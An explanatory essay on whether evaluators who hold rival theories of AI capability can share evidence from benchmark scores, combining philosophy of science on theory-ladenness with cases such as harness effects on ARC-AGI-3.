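# Whether evaluators with rival theories can share evidence from AI benchmarks

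## What a benchmark result reports and where evaluators disagree

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers, AI companies and government institutes run models on benchmarks to compare the models and judge what they can do, and the result is usually a single percentage. Two competent evaluators can accept the same percentage and disagree about what it shows, because they have different ideas of what the tested ability is and how a model might answer correctly without it. Whether they still share a body of evidence is a practical question for AI testing and a version of an older question in the philosophy of science, about how far observations depend on the observer's theories.

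Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 reasoning questions right. One evaluator, the reasoning theorist, holds that a model can pass such questions only by reasoning. Another, the recall theorist, holds that recalling similar published questions is enough. Each has a theory of capability, which is an account of what the ability is and how it, or something else, produces correct answers. The two can agree on most of the steps between writing a question and concluding that "this model can reason".

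### From the questions to the score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and point out that a benchmark's items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Many designers do not sample with much care. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3% used only datasets that were readily available, and another 27.0% did so in part. The choice of items can matter in ways that are not obvious. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on it is a poor guide to success with large numbers. Anyone who treats the score of 90 as more than a fact about these hundred questions assumes that they fairly represent the rest.

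Testers give a model its questions through a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits they use to run the test. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures: one selects the text that the model receives, another carries out the model's actions and updates the record, and the last ends the episode. For a hundred short questions the harness may be little more than an instruction and a length limit, but on long tasks it can determine the result. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. The model scored 38.3% when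 OpenAI's staff retained the reasoning and had the history summarised instead. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later tested a newer model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in one adapted to the provider's own features. At the low setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

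Not every change of harness has this much effect. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared swapping the harness with rerunning the same one, and on a set of hard tasks each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. The same paper cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so some reported harness effects come from how well the harness was connected. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, and found reliability from about 0.15 on one web-browsing benchmark (with a very wide margin of error) to 0.85 on another benchmark. An evaluator who credits a score to the model assumes that the harness neither held the model back nor did its work for it, and that assumption needs checking for each benchmark.

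A model's response is normally sampled from a distribution over possible responses, so a second run can differ from the first even when nothing has changed. An evaluator who relies on a single run assumes that it was typical.

Marking classifies each output as right or wrong. Most often, a program compares the answer with a key. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. The evaluator has to assume that the key is correct and that no right answer was marked wrong because of its format. Marking also tends to discard the evidence most relevant to our two evaluators. A program that compares only final answers gives a correct answer the same mark whether the model worked the problem out or had seen a nearly identical one in training. Bean and colleagues also observe that, for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether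 the answer is right.

After marking comes averaging. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the usual calculation as an "empirical error":

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to item i, yᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model in the example has an error of 10/100. The formula gives every item the same weight and does not record which items the model missed. The recall theorist would want to know if the ten failures were exactly the ten questions with no published counterpart, but the average does not show this.

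The result is a score report, which states what a given model scored on given items under a stated set-up and makes no claim about capability. In the example, it would read roughly: this version of the model, with this prompt and no tools, gave the keyed answer to 90 of these 100 questions. The set-up belongs in the statement. When OpenAI published its higher figure, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, told The Decoder that providers could use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". Published scores often leave the set-up out. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain that people read the same number as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the whole agent, model and harness together. They think only the last reading is well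 defined under current reporting. Their argument concerns long, multi-step tasks and has less force for a hundred short questions, but even there an unreported search tool would matter a great deal to the recall theorist.

### From the score to a decision

A capability claim, such as "the model can reason", is a statement that a model has or lacks an ability that extends beyond the items tested. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities, but the two are different. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the general point as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and that more ambitious inferences need more assumptions.

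They break the inference from a benchmark score to an ability into steps. *Generalization* extends the result from the test items to new items of the same kind. It is safe if the test items are independent of the model (nobody trained the model on them, for instance), randomly drawn from one population, and numerous enough. *Extrapolation* extends the result to other benchmarks for the same ability, and requires performance to hold up when the questions, their source or the scoring rule change. *Conceptualization* extends the result to the ability itself, and requires the benchmark to capture what is essential to that ability.

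The same benchmark results can support one inference but not another. When other researchers rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse than on the original, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is a decent guide to which model is better, but a poor one to how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

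The reasoning theorist and the recall theorist might agree about generalization. If the model recalls similar published questions, it should also do well on another hundred questions of the same kind, so both theorists could forecast a score near 90. They would expect different results on questions unlike any in print. They disagree outright about conceptualization, because the recall theorist does not accept that success on this test requires reasoning.

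Psychologists have terms for this last step. A construct is an attribute, such as reasoning, that nobody observes directly and that testers infer from test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test supports claims about the construct it is said to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three rival accounts of what secures this validity. GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, is close to the example. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, and ask for more clarity where people extend the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also note that models did markedly worse on a newly written set of similar questions, a sign that some of the original questions, or close variants, had probably got into the training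 data.

GPT-6 Astra's results on the puzzle games set off a similar public dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, did not question the percentages. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the success "great and impressive" but says it remains unknown how robust the ability is. He also disputes the view of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the model amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize calls the scores a major milestone and also declines to call the model AGI.

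The forecast or decision comes last. A law firm might use the score to decide whether to give the model disputes that resemble no published case. That decision depends on the capability claim and on judgements about how much harm errors would do and who would bear it, so two partners who agree about what the model can do may still vote differently. In the example, the disagreement starts earlier, with the capability claim. The same score of 90 gives the reasoning theorist grounds for trying the model on unfamiliar cases but gives the recall theorist none.

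### Evidence as a neutral arbiter

A natural reply is that the two evaluators should gather more evidence. This reply relies on a view that Thomas Kelly describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), that a central function of evidence is to act as a neutral arbiter between rival theories. On this view, objective people let the evidence guide them, so their views should converge as shared evidence accumulates. Any remaining disagreement is fragile, because a decisive experiment could end it at any time.

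This picture requires evidence to be independent of theory in some sense, and Kelly argues that the plausible sense concerns justification. A theory depends on observations for its support, but a person can be justified in believing that they observed something without having a theory of why it happened. Both our evaluators can know that the model answered question 37 correctly without knowing how it did so. This doesn't require scientists to gather data before they have any hypotheses, which nobody now thinks they should do, since a hypothesis tells them which data to gather. It also helps if the evidence is public, so that different observers can obtain it for themselves. Benchmarks look promising on both counts, at least where outsiders can run the same items through the same harness. The hope is for an evidential base (a set of statements that all parties to a dispute accept as evidence)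 rich enough to settle the dispute.

Evaluators can disagree at several points, and some of these disagreements make it harder to share evidence than others. The mildest is a difference in background theory, the beliefs that link a result to a hypothesis. Kelly's example is Koplik spots, which are a reliable sign of measles. A doctor who knows this treats the spots as evidence of measles, while a person who has never heard of them reasonably does not. Both agree that the patient has the spots, and a medical textbook would quickly settle their disagreement. The reasoning theorist and the recall theorist also differ in background theory, because they disagree about what could have produced the right answers. Their dispute would be as easy to settle if one merely lacked a fact that the other could supply, such as a list of what was in the training data. But often nobody outside the company has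 that list, and even with it, they might disagree about how closely a training question must resemble a benchmark question to count as similar.

People can also share the result and all the relevant background facts and still disagree about what the result supports. Kelly describes two eminent scientists who know the evidence thoroughly but hold incompatible theories. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, thought that both could be rational because they worked within different paradigms. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap traced such differences to inductive methods, and Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, trace them to how probable each person thought the theories were at the start. On any of these views, there may be no further fact that would lead the two to agree. Two evaluators could be in this position if they had read the same training records and agreed that recall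 explains some of the 90 answers, but one began far more doubtful than the other that language models reason at all.

The most radical disagreement is over how to describe the result. If rivals cannot agree on a description, they have nothing in common to argue from. "The model gave the keyed answer to 90 questions" seems acceptable to both sides. But a recall theorist would reject "The model solved 90 reasoning problems", because they deny that the model solved anything. They may also deny that these are reasoning problems, since a good memory is enough to pass them. Calling the

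 benchmark a reasoning test in its title can settle that second question in the reasoning theorist's favour before anybody has run a model.

### Three kinds of theory-ladenness

Philosophers discuss the problem of description as part of theory-ladenness, the dependence of an observation, its description or a measurement on theoretical assumptions. Nora Boyd and Jim Bogen distinguish several kinds of theory-ladenness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009).

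Theory can affect perception. The psychologists Bruner and Postman gave people brief glimpses of trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, and the subjects reported seeing an ordinary red one. They described the card correctly only after repeated showings. This effect has little bearing on a test that a program marks against a key, but it may matter more when a person reads a model's working and forms an impression of whether it looks like reasoning.

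Theory can affect the *meaning of terms*. Two investigators may both record a "temperature" but mean different things by it if one believes that heat is a fluid called caloric and the other believes that it is the motion of particles. In the dispute over the 90 questions, evaluators with rival theories may likewise mean different things by "solved".

Measurement also depends on theory. A thermometer reading gives a patient's temperature only if certain claims about thermometers are true, such as that this type, used in this way, tracks body heat closely enough. The nurse doesn't need to have thought about those claims, but if they are false, the reading is worthless. Boyd and Bogen hold that all observation is theory-laden in this sense.

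The same goes for benchmark scores. An evaluator who takes 13.3% as a measure of how well GPT-5.6 Sol learns new games has to assume that discarding the model's reasoning after every move does not greatly harm its ability to learn. OpenAI rejected that assumption. ARC Prize used the plain harness to make comparisons between companies fair and shortcomings easy to see. The reasoning theorist and the recall theorist, however, agree that the model in their case got 90, because both trust the prompt, the answer key and the count.

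## The view that evaluators can share a neutral record of the test

When two evaluators disagree about whether a model "solved 90 reasoning problems", they can replace the disputed words with weaker ones. "Solved" can become "answered correctly", and if somebody doubts the answer key, "answered correctly" can become "gave the answer in the key". Eventually they reach a description both accept, and they can then argue about what the result supports without also arguing about what happened. Similarly, lawyers on both sides of a case may agree before trial that a car was travelling at 50 miles an hour and leave the court to decide whether that was negligent.

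This is the best case for a neutral record. It allows that evaluators have theories and that every measurement rests on assumptions. It requires only that the parties to a dispute can find an earlier, weaker description they both already accept.

### Protocol sentences and observation sentences

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, wanted to test scientific theories against basic reports of observation, which they called protocol sentences. Kelly notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that they agreed the content of these sentences must be restricted but argued fiercely about how.

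One option was to let observers report only their own sensations, since people seem least likely to be wrong about how things look to them. Carnap had started from private experience in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928). But nobody else can check a private experience. Boyd and Bogen, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe a woman who reports how a litmus solution looked to her. Her listeners cannot tell whether they would use the same words for the same experience. In a 1932 paper, translated as *The Unity of Science*, Carnap argued that a report of seeing red can be translated into a statement about the state of the observer's body, which other people can in principle examine. By *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), he was using the observable properties of ordinary things, such as a colour that a person can identify with a few looks. Carl Hempel, a younger ally of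 the Circle, later gave similarly public examples, including a pointer that coincides with a mark on a dial.

A benchmark evaluator can likewise separate impressions from what others can check. "The model seemed to understand the question" describes the reader's impression, but anyone with the files can check that the output for question 37 and the answer key are both "42".

Otto Neurath, a sociologist and a member of the Circle, thought that Carnap's 1932 paper still gave protocol sentences too much authority, because it treated them as needing no justification. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), Neurath replied that scientists can give up any sentence, including a protocol, that conflicts with the rest of what they accept. He wanted a protocol to name the observer, the time and the act of perceiving, roughly in the form "Otto noted at 3:17 that he had perceived a table in the room at 3:15."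 If later readers suspect that Otto was hallucinating, they know which report to withdraw. Similarly, a benchmark log that gives the software version and time of each run helps evaluators identify which results to withdraw when somebody finds a bug.

Karl Popper, a critic of the Circle, went further in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). He argued that tests end in "basic statements", which say that an observable event happened at a particular place and time. Experience can prompt researchers to accept a basic statement but cannot prove it. They decide to accept it when nobody sees a reason to keep testing, and they can reopen that decision later. If the recall theorist doubts the mark on question 37, the two evaluators can compare the output with the answer key. If they then doubt the key, they can work through the question themselves. They stop when neither wants to continue, and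 Popper would say that a score report needs no firmer foundation.

In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine defined an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same sensory stimulation. This makes neutrality relative to a community, and Quine accepted that a sentence might count as observational among specialists but not among the wider public. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he added that an observation sentence is free of theory when people take it whole, as a response to a situation, and theory-laden when they take it word by word. An enthusiast and a sceptic who see a tick appear on a screen may both say "it got that one right", although they would explain "right" differently.

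The logical empiricists, the wider movement that included the Circle, never found the universal observation language they wanted, and Boyd and Bogen report that most philosophers have stopped looking. They add that people can still want shared ground on which to assess evidence for themselves. This was urgent for the empiricists, who were answering the Nazi claim that physics fit for Einstein was unfit for German students. Two evaluators need only wording that they both accept for this test, which is much less than a universal language.

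### Data and phenomena

In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), Bogen and James Woodward distinguish data from phenomena. Data are the particular records an experiment produces, such as thermometer readings or photographs. Phenomena are stable features of the world that researchers infer from data and could also detect by other methods. People who agree on the record can still disagree about which phenomena to infer from it.

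Their best-known example is the melting point of lead. A chemist who melts several samples gets readings that scatter around 327 °C, and perhaps none of them equals the true value. The chemist infers the melting point from the whole set, using assumptions about what caused the scatter. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but nobody expects it to explain why the fourth reading was a little low, perhaps because of a draught.

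In a benchmark, the individual marked answers are data, while "this model solves novel puzzles" describes a phenomenon that an evaluator infers from them. A good theory of the model's abilities should explain the phenomenon but need not explain why the model got question 52 wrong. The reasoning theorist and the recall theorist can therefore share all the data and still reasonably disagree about the phenomenon.

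The example of lead also shows why repeating the test may not help the evaluators. More readings reduce the effect of random scatter, and more runs of the model do the same for its score. But a chemist with an impure sample can take a thousand readings and get a precise melting point for the wrong substance. If the training data contains questions very similar to the benchmark's, the model may score 90 every time, as both theories predict.

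### Proposals to test whether observers agree

The claim that people with rival theories can agree on a report can be tested by experiment. Votsis (2018), in *Theory-ladenness*, compares two ways to test it. He thinks the usual evidence from psychology is weaker than it looks, because many experiments use blurred or ambiguous images, or ask for a judgement moments after leading the subject to believe something. Scientists seldom work under such conditions. The same objection seems to apply to Bruner and Postman's experiment, in which subjects saw playing cards only briefly.

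In 2015 Gerhard Schurz proposed a criterion for concepts called "ostensive learnability". A concept meets it if people can learn the concept from being shown examples, whatever they already believe. Schurz required the criterion to rely on senses that all humans share, to be testable, and not to depend on how one culture talks. "Round fruit" should meet the criterion, while "magnetic field" should not. Votsis's own design, like Schurz's, makes people with different theoretical backgrounds rely on little but their observational judgement. If their judgements converged, this would support the view that theory-neutral observation is possible.

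Votsis presents both as designs and writes conditionally about what convergence would show, so they offer the case for neutral reports an experimental programme but no results. He says that convergence is necessary but not sufficient for accurate reports, since two people can agree and both be wrong. He also argues that accuracy would be the best explanation of widespread agreement. That seems right for observers who look independently, but two evaluators who run the same faulty marking program will agree perfectly, and their shared evidence will include a false score.

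Evaluators can agree on score reports more easily than on most observations, because a program matches the answers to a key and they have little to perceive themselves. A more informative test would be to show recordings of a model playing unfamiliar games to people who disagree about AI. They would probably agree about which games it finished, but it is much less clear whether they would agree that it "explored systematically".

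### A report that both evaluators could sign

For the model that got 90 out of 100, a suitable report might read:

> On 3 November we sent version 4.1 of the model these 100 questions, once each and in separate sessions, with the attached instruction, no tools and no internet access. A program compared each final answer with the attached key. The answers matched on 90 questions and did not match on questions 4, 11, 19, 23, 38, 52, 57, 71, 86 and 90.

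To stay neutral, the record leaves out a good deal. It uses only the phrase "these questions" because the recall theorist denies that they require reasoning. It doesn't describe them as new, because neither evaluator knows everything in the training data. It uses "matched" instead of "correct" so that either evaluator can challenge the answer key later. The recall theorist will insist on the clause about internet access, and both will want the list of failures, since each hopes to find a pattern in it.

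If the model left some questions blank, the report should list them separately. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model could not produce full outputs. This is reasonable, but a reader who sees only "incorrect" cannot tell a wrong answer from a missing one.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores of November 2026

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are a harder case for the view, because the parties are companies with products to sell and the percentage score needs explaining. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the official metric compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline and combines the results. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline, not just finishing every game. ARC Prize tested about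 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions, counting only those who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, while ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. Both statements can be true if some people can solve each game, but they would give a casual reader very different ideas of what "human level" means.

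OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by model, gives Astra 100.00% and Fable 97.72% without naming the harness for either. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra got its 100% with a provider adapter, ARC Prize's name for a set-up that uses the developer's own features. Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable scored 79% in the standard harness, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable's 97.72% is so much higher that it almost certainly came from an adapted set-up too.

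| Model | Standard harness | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% (harness inferred) |

An OpenAI engineer and a sceptic could both accept this table and still disagree about which system ARC Prize had tested. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Discussing an earlier model in July, OpenAI argued that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained. On that view, 70.3% is the score of a version of Astra with part of its memory removed. Someone who thinks of the model as the network alone might answer that 100% is the score of Astra plus OpenAI's memory software. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and the adapter to measure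 how well a model does with its provider's own tools. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which gives that harness a significance beyond the score itself.

People can disagree even about what counts as "standard." ARC Prize defends the plain harness as fair, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the main dispute in July was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection that lacked certain features. If it had, a shared interface may still have suited some companies' models better than others. A signed report would avoid the word "fair" and list what the model could remember.

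Which model did better also depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost nine points in the standard harness, and Astra leads by about two in the adapted one. A buyer who plans to use OpenAI's own software has reason to look at the adapted results, while a researcher comparing what models do through one plain interface has reason to look at the standard ones. Neither should rely much on a small gap, because a score can change a lot in an unexpected direction even when the model and harness stay the same. When ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none", about twice its score at "low".

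Evaluators soon disagree about the figures when the set-up isn't reported. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9% in a sentence that names no harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own harness. The correction is fair, but the two scores differ in reasoning setting as well as harness. The 99.9% came from "high" and the 62.7% from "max". At "high", the benchmark's own harness gave 54.8%, so the gap at the same setting was larger than the article suggested.

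Readers of ARC Prize's list of results could make a similar mistake. The list shows the score rising from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. The first figure came from the official harness, while the second matches GPT-6 Astra's score with the adapter. With the official harness in both months, the score would rise from 7.78% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Some scores are hard to credit to any one model. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. They report 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models. One model played every game, the other replayed any game that scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each game. They got 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol and a similar rule, far above the two scores that OpenAI had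 reported for the same model and games. A shared record can include all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cannot list any of them simply as "GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games", because that description fits all three.

### How much a thin report can exclude

Neutral wording makes the shared record less useful. To write a record they would both sign, the evaluators in the example removed "solved", "reasoning" and "new", the words that made people interested in the test. The record now lists only settings and matches. Two people could sign every score report published this year and still disagree about every capability claim based on those reports. A law firm deciding whether to trust the model with an unfamiliar case would learn little from their agreement.

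This objection is serious, but a thin report still rules out some claims. If each of the 100 questions had four options, a model guessing at random would have less than a 1 in 10⁴² chance of getting 90 or more right, so neither evaluator could still claim that the model was guessing.

The ARC-AGI-3 results also contradicted an informed prediction. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now says its expectation holds for brute-force approaches but not for the leading models. It could revise its view without settling what intelligence is, because the prediction was about the number of actions, which the logs record.

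The set-up affects which claims a score can rule out. Schema's results leave open whether a model needs a harness that tells it to work like a physicist. The adapter preserves and condenses the model's own work, so Astra's 100% is strong evidence that a model can play these games efficiently without such instructions. Evaluators need the standard score, not this one, to judge whether a model needs more than its own written notes.

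A report can rule out a claim only if the claim predicts some result on the items tested. The reasoning theorist and the recall theorist both expected a score near 90, so that score doesn't count against either theory, but the list of failures might. If the recall theorist had predicted which ten questions the model would miss, and it missed ten others, the same neutral report would count against that version of the theory.

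The parties can also record more than scores. ARC Prize published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while it played, in a dense shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. ARC Prize describes the notes as part of a compact symbolic model of the game. Marcus doubts much of what others conclude from the score, but he accepts this description and calls it vindicating, because he has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He and the benchmark's makers therefore agree on more than the score. But Marcus had theoretical reasons to welcome the phrase "symbolic world model", and a recall theorist who accepted every character of the notes might prefer to call them shorthand.

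## The view that theory enters the result itself

Rewording a report can remove a disputed theory from its vocabulary, but it can't undo any choices the testers made because of that theory. The theory may have shaped which questions they asked, what they recorded and what they would have counted as a failure. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought that theory shaped scientific results in this way. Some went further and thought that rival camps had no common result to reword.

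### Testing hypotheses in groups

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that an experiment in physics always involves theory as well as observation. He imagined a visitor to a laboratory who finds a physicist watching a swinging piece of iron with a small mirror attached. The physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can't see resistance by watching the mirror, and would have to learn some electrical theory to understand the answer.

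Duhem concluded that physicists cannot test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction O from a hypothesis H, they also need assumptions A₁ to Aₙ about the instruments and conditions:

(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

If O does not occur, at least one statement on the left is false, but the failure does not show which. Duhem's example was the theory that light consists of particles. Newton's version implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but in 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that Foucault had refuted Newton's assumptions as a whole, and that someone might still build a particle theory that fitted the result.

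OpenAI's dispute with ARC Prize had the same form. A critic could blame the model for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games, while OpenAI blamed the harness. Duhem thought physicists settle such cases by "good sense", because logic alone cannot. Evaluators can often do better, since they can change a suspect assumption and run the test again. When OpenAI changed the harness, the score nearly tripled but stayed below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so the harness did not explain the whole shortfall.

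### What Tycho and Kepler saw at dawn

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined two astronomers watching the dawn from a hill. Tycho Brahe believes that the sun moves around a stationary earth, while Johannes Kepler believes that the earth turns. Hanson allowed that in one sense they see the same thing, because the same light reaches similar eyes. But Tycho sees the sun climbing above a fixed horizon, and Kepler sees the horizon dropping away from a fixed sun. Hanson argued that their knowledge of how the sun and earth behave is already part of the seeing, rather than an interpretation added afterward to an identical picture. He therefore called seeing a "theory-laden" undertaking.

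Something similar can happen when people read a model's working. Someone who thinks the model is reasoning sees it check a step, while someone who thinks it is recalling text sees a phrase that often follows such steps in textbooks, and neither feels that they are drawing an inference.

Hanson's own example suggests a limit to the problem, though. Tycho and Kepler could both record when the edge of the sun cleared the horizon. Kepler also used the positions of Mars that Tycho had measured to work out its elliptical orbit, as part of a theory that Tycho would have rejected.

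When expectations distort what people report, others can sometimes detect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute in the 1920s between the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson. Pettersson's assistants saw faint flashes on a screen, which they took as signs of particles from disintegrating atoms, and Rutherford's assistants did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, sometimes arranged the equipment so that no particles could reach the screen. The assistants still reported flashes at nearly the same rate, and both sides agreed to discard the data. An evaluator could run a similar test on people who see reasoning in transcripts by secretly including transcripts whose steps a program had shuffled.

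### Incommensurability

Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, in separate works of 1962, took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. Kuhn thought that scientists in rival paradigms likewise lack a common measure. They disagree about which problems matter and what would solve them, and they use the same words with different meanings. He also wrote that, in some sense, they work in different worlds.

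Feyerabend argued mainly about meaning. He held that observational terms get their meaning from theories, so a new theory changes what people report as well as how they explain it. Medieval physicists said that a thrown stone keeps moving because of an inner force called impetus. A Newtonian can multiply the stone's mass by its velocity and get the number that a medieval physicist would assign to the impetus. But the Newtonian calls this quantity momentum and denies that any force is needed to keep the stone moving. Newton's theory has no term that means what "impetus" meant.

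Some people conclude from these arguments that rivals share no description of a result at all. A weaker claim is that every description that bears on their dispute assumes some theory.

The strong claim fits the history badly. Joseph Priestley believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, while Antoine Lavoisier came to believe that it uses up oxygen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Priestley taught Lavoisier a test for gases, in which the experimenter runs the gas into a tube of water, adds what we now call nitric oxide, and notes how far the water level changes. Priestley thought this change measured phlogiston. Lavoisier later decided it measured free oxygen, but he kept reporting the same levels. The two also gave similar figures for how long mice lived and candles burned in closed jars. Kuhn later limited incommensurability to small groups of connected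 terms and said that rival theories share most of their vocabulary. Even in geometry, where the term comes from, anyone can calculate that the diagonal of a square is about 1.414 times its side.

The weaker claim still holds. A water level is evidence about burning only when combined with a theory of what moved the water. Similarly, Jo and Wilson (2025) say in *Position* that anyone who treats an AI test score as evidence of capability already presupposes a theory of what capability is.

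Theory also affects what people think worth recording. Kuhn suggested that an Aristotelian watching a pendulum would have measured the stone's weight, its height and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Each could accept the other's figures but find them useless. The recall theorist would want to know how closely each benchmark question resembles something in the training data, and a tester who never thought of recall may not have kept the means to check. Like scientists, evaluators can go back and measure what they missed, but only while the company still offers that version of the model.

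### Testing a theory with its own instruments

Even if theory selects the observations and gives them their meaning, a theory can still fail its own tests. Peter Kosso argues in *Observation* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the theories behind an observation need not include the one being tested. An astronomer who uses a telescope relies on optics, and optics doesn't guarantee that the observations will support any particular theory of the planets.

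This reply applies well to score reports. The tester who reports 90 matches relies on an answer key and a program that compares text, neither of which depends on the assumption that language models reason. But the reply doesn't support the further claim that the model can reason. To infer that from 90 matches, the reasoning theorist needs the premise that only reasoning produces such answers, which is the theory in dispute. That premise would need independent support, such as a search of the training data that found nothing similar.

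An observation can test a theory even when it rests on that theory. Allan Franklin and colleagues asked in a 1989 paper whether this is possible, and Harold Brown's 1993 reply was titled "A Theory-Laden Observation Can Test the Theory". For example, someone who believes that everything expands when it warms up might measure temperature with a mercury thermometer, which works because mercury expands. They could still discover that water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, which contradicts their theory.

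In the Michelson–Morley experiments, Albert Michelson assumed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and tried to measure the earth's speed through it. He compared light along two arms at right angles and expected the pattern of light to shift as the apparatus turned. It did not shift as the theory required, and physicists came to treat the result as evidence against the aether. According to Ronald Laymon's analysis, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michelson also assumed that the arms kept their length. Defenders of the aether later proposed that motion shortens them. But Michelson could have made either assumption when he measured the arms, with no practical difference to the result.

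James Woodward makes the same point about Robert Millikan, who measured the charge on oil drops. Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units, but his apparatus could have produced results that showed otherwise. In April 1912, however, he wrote "Publish" in his notebook beside the data for one drop, calculated a charge that didn't fit, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out. At least for that drop, he wouldn't accept an unwelcome result that his apparatus had produced. An evaluator who reruns only the disappointing tests does something similar, although readers can allow for it if the evaluator states the rule for reruns, as the makers of the Schema harness did.

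A benchmark score can contradict a designer's expectation that a model will do well, but it is much harder for a score to contradict the designer's theory of capability. The claim that only reasoning passes the test is compatible with both a score of 90 and a score of 10. To refute it, somebody needs a system that passes and that both sides agree cannot be reasoning.

In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues studied a popular test in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone, and it got about 67% right, compared with about a third for guessing. Nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so the classifier must have used clues in how people had written the second sentences. The researchers had used the benchmark's own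 items and answer key to refute the idea that a good score on it required inference.

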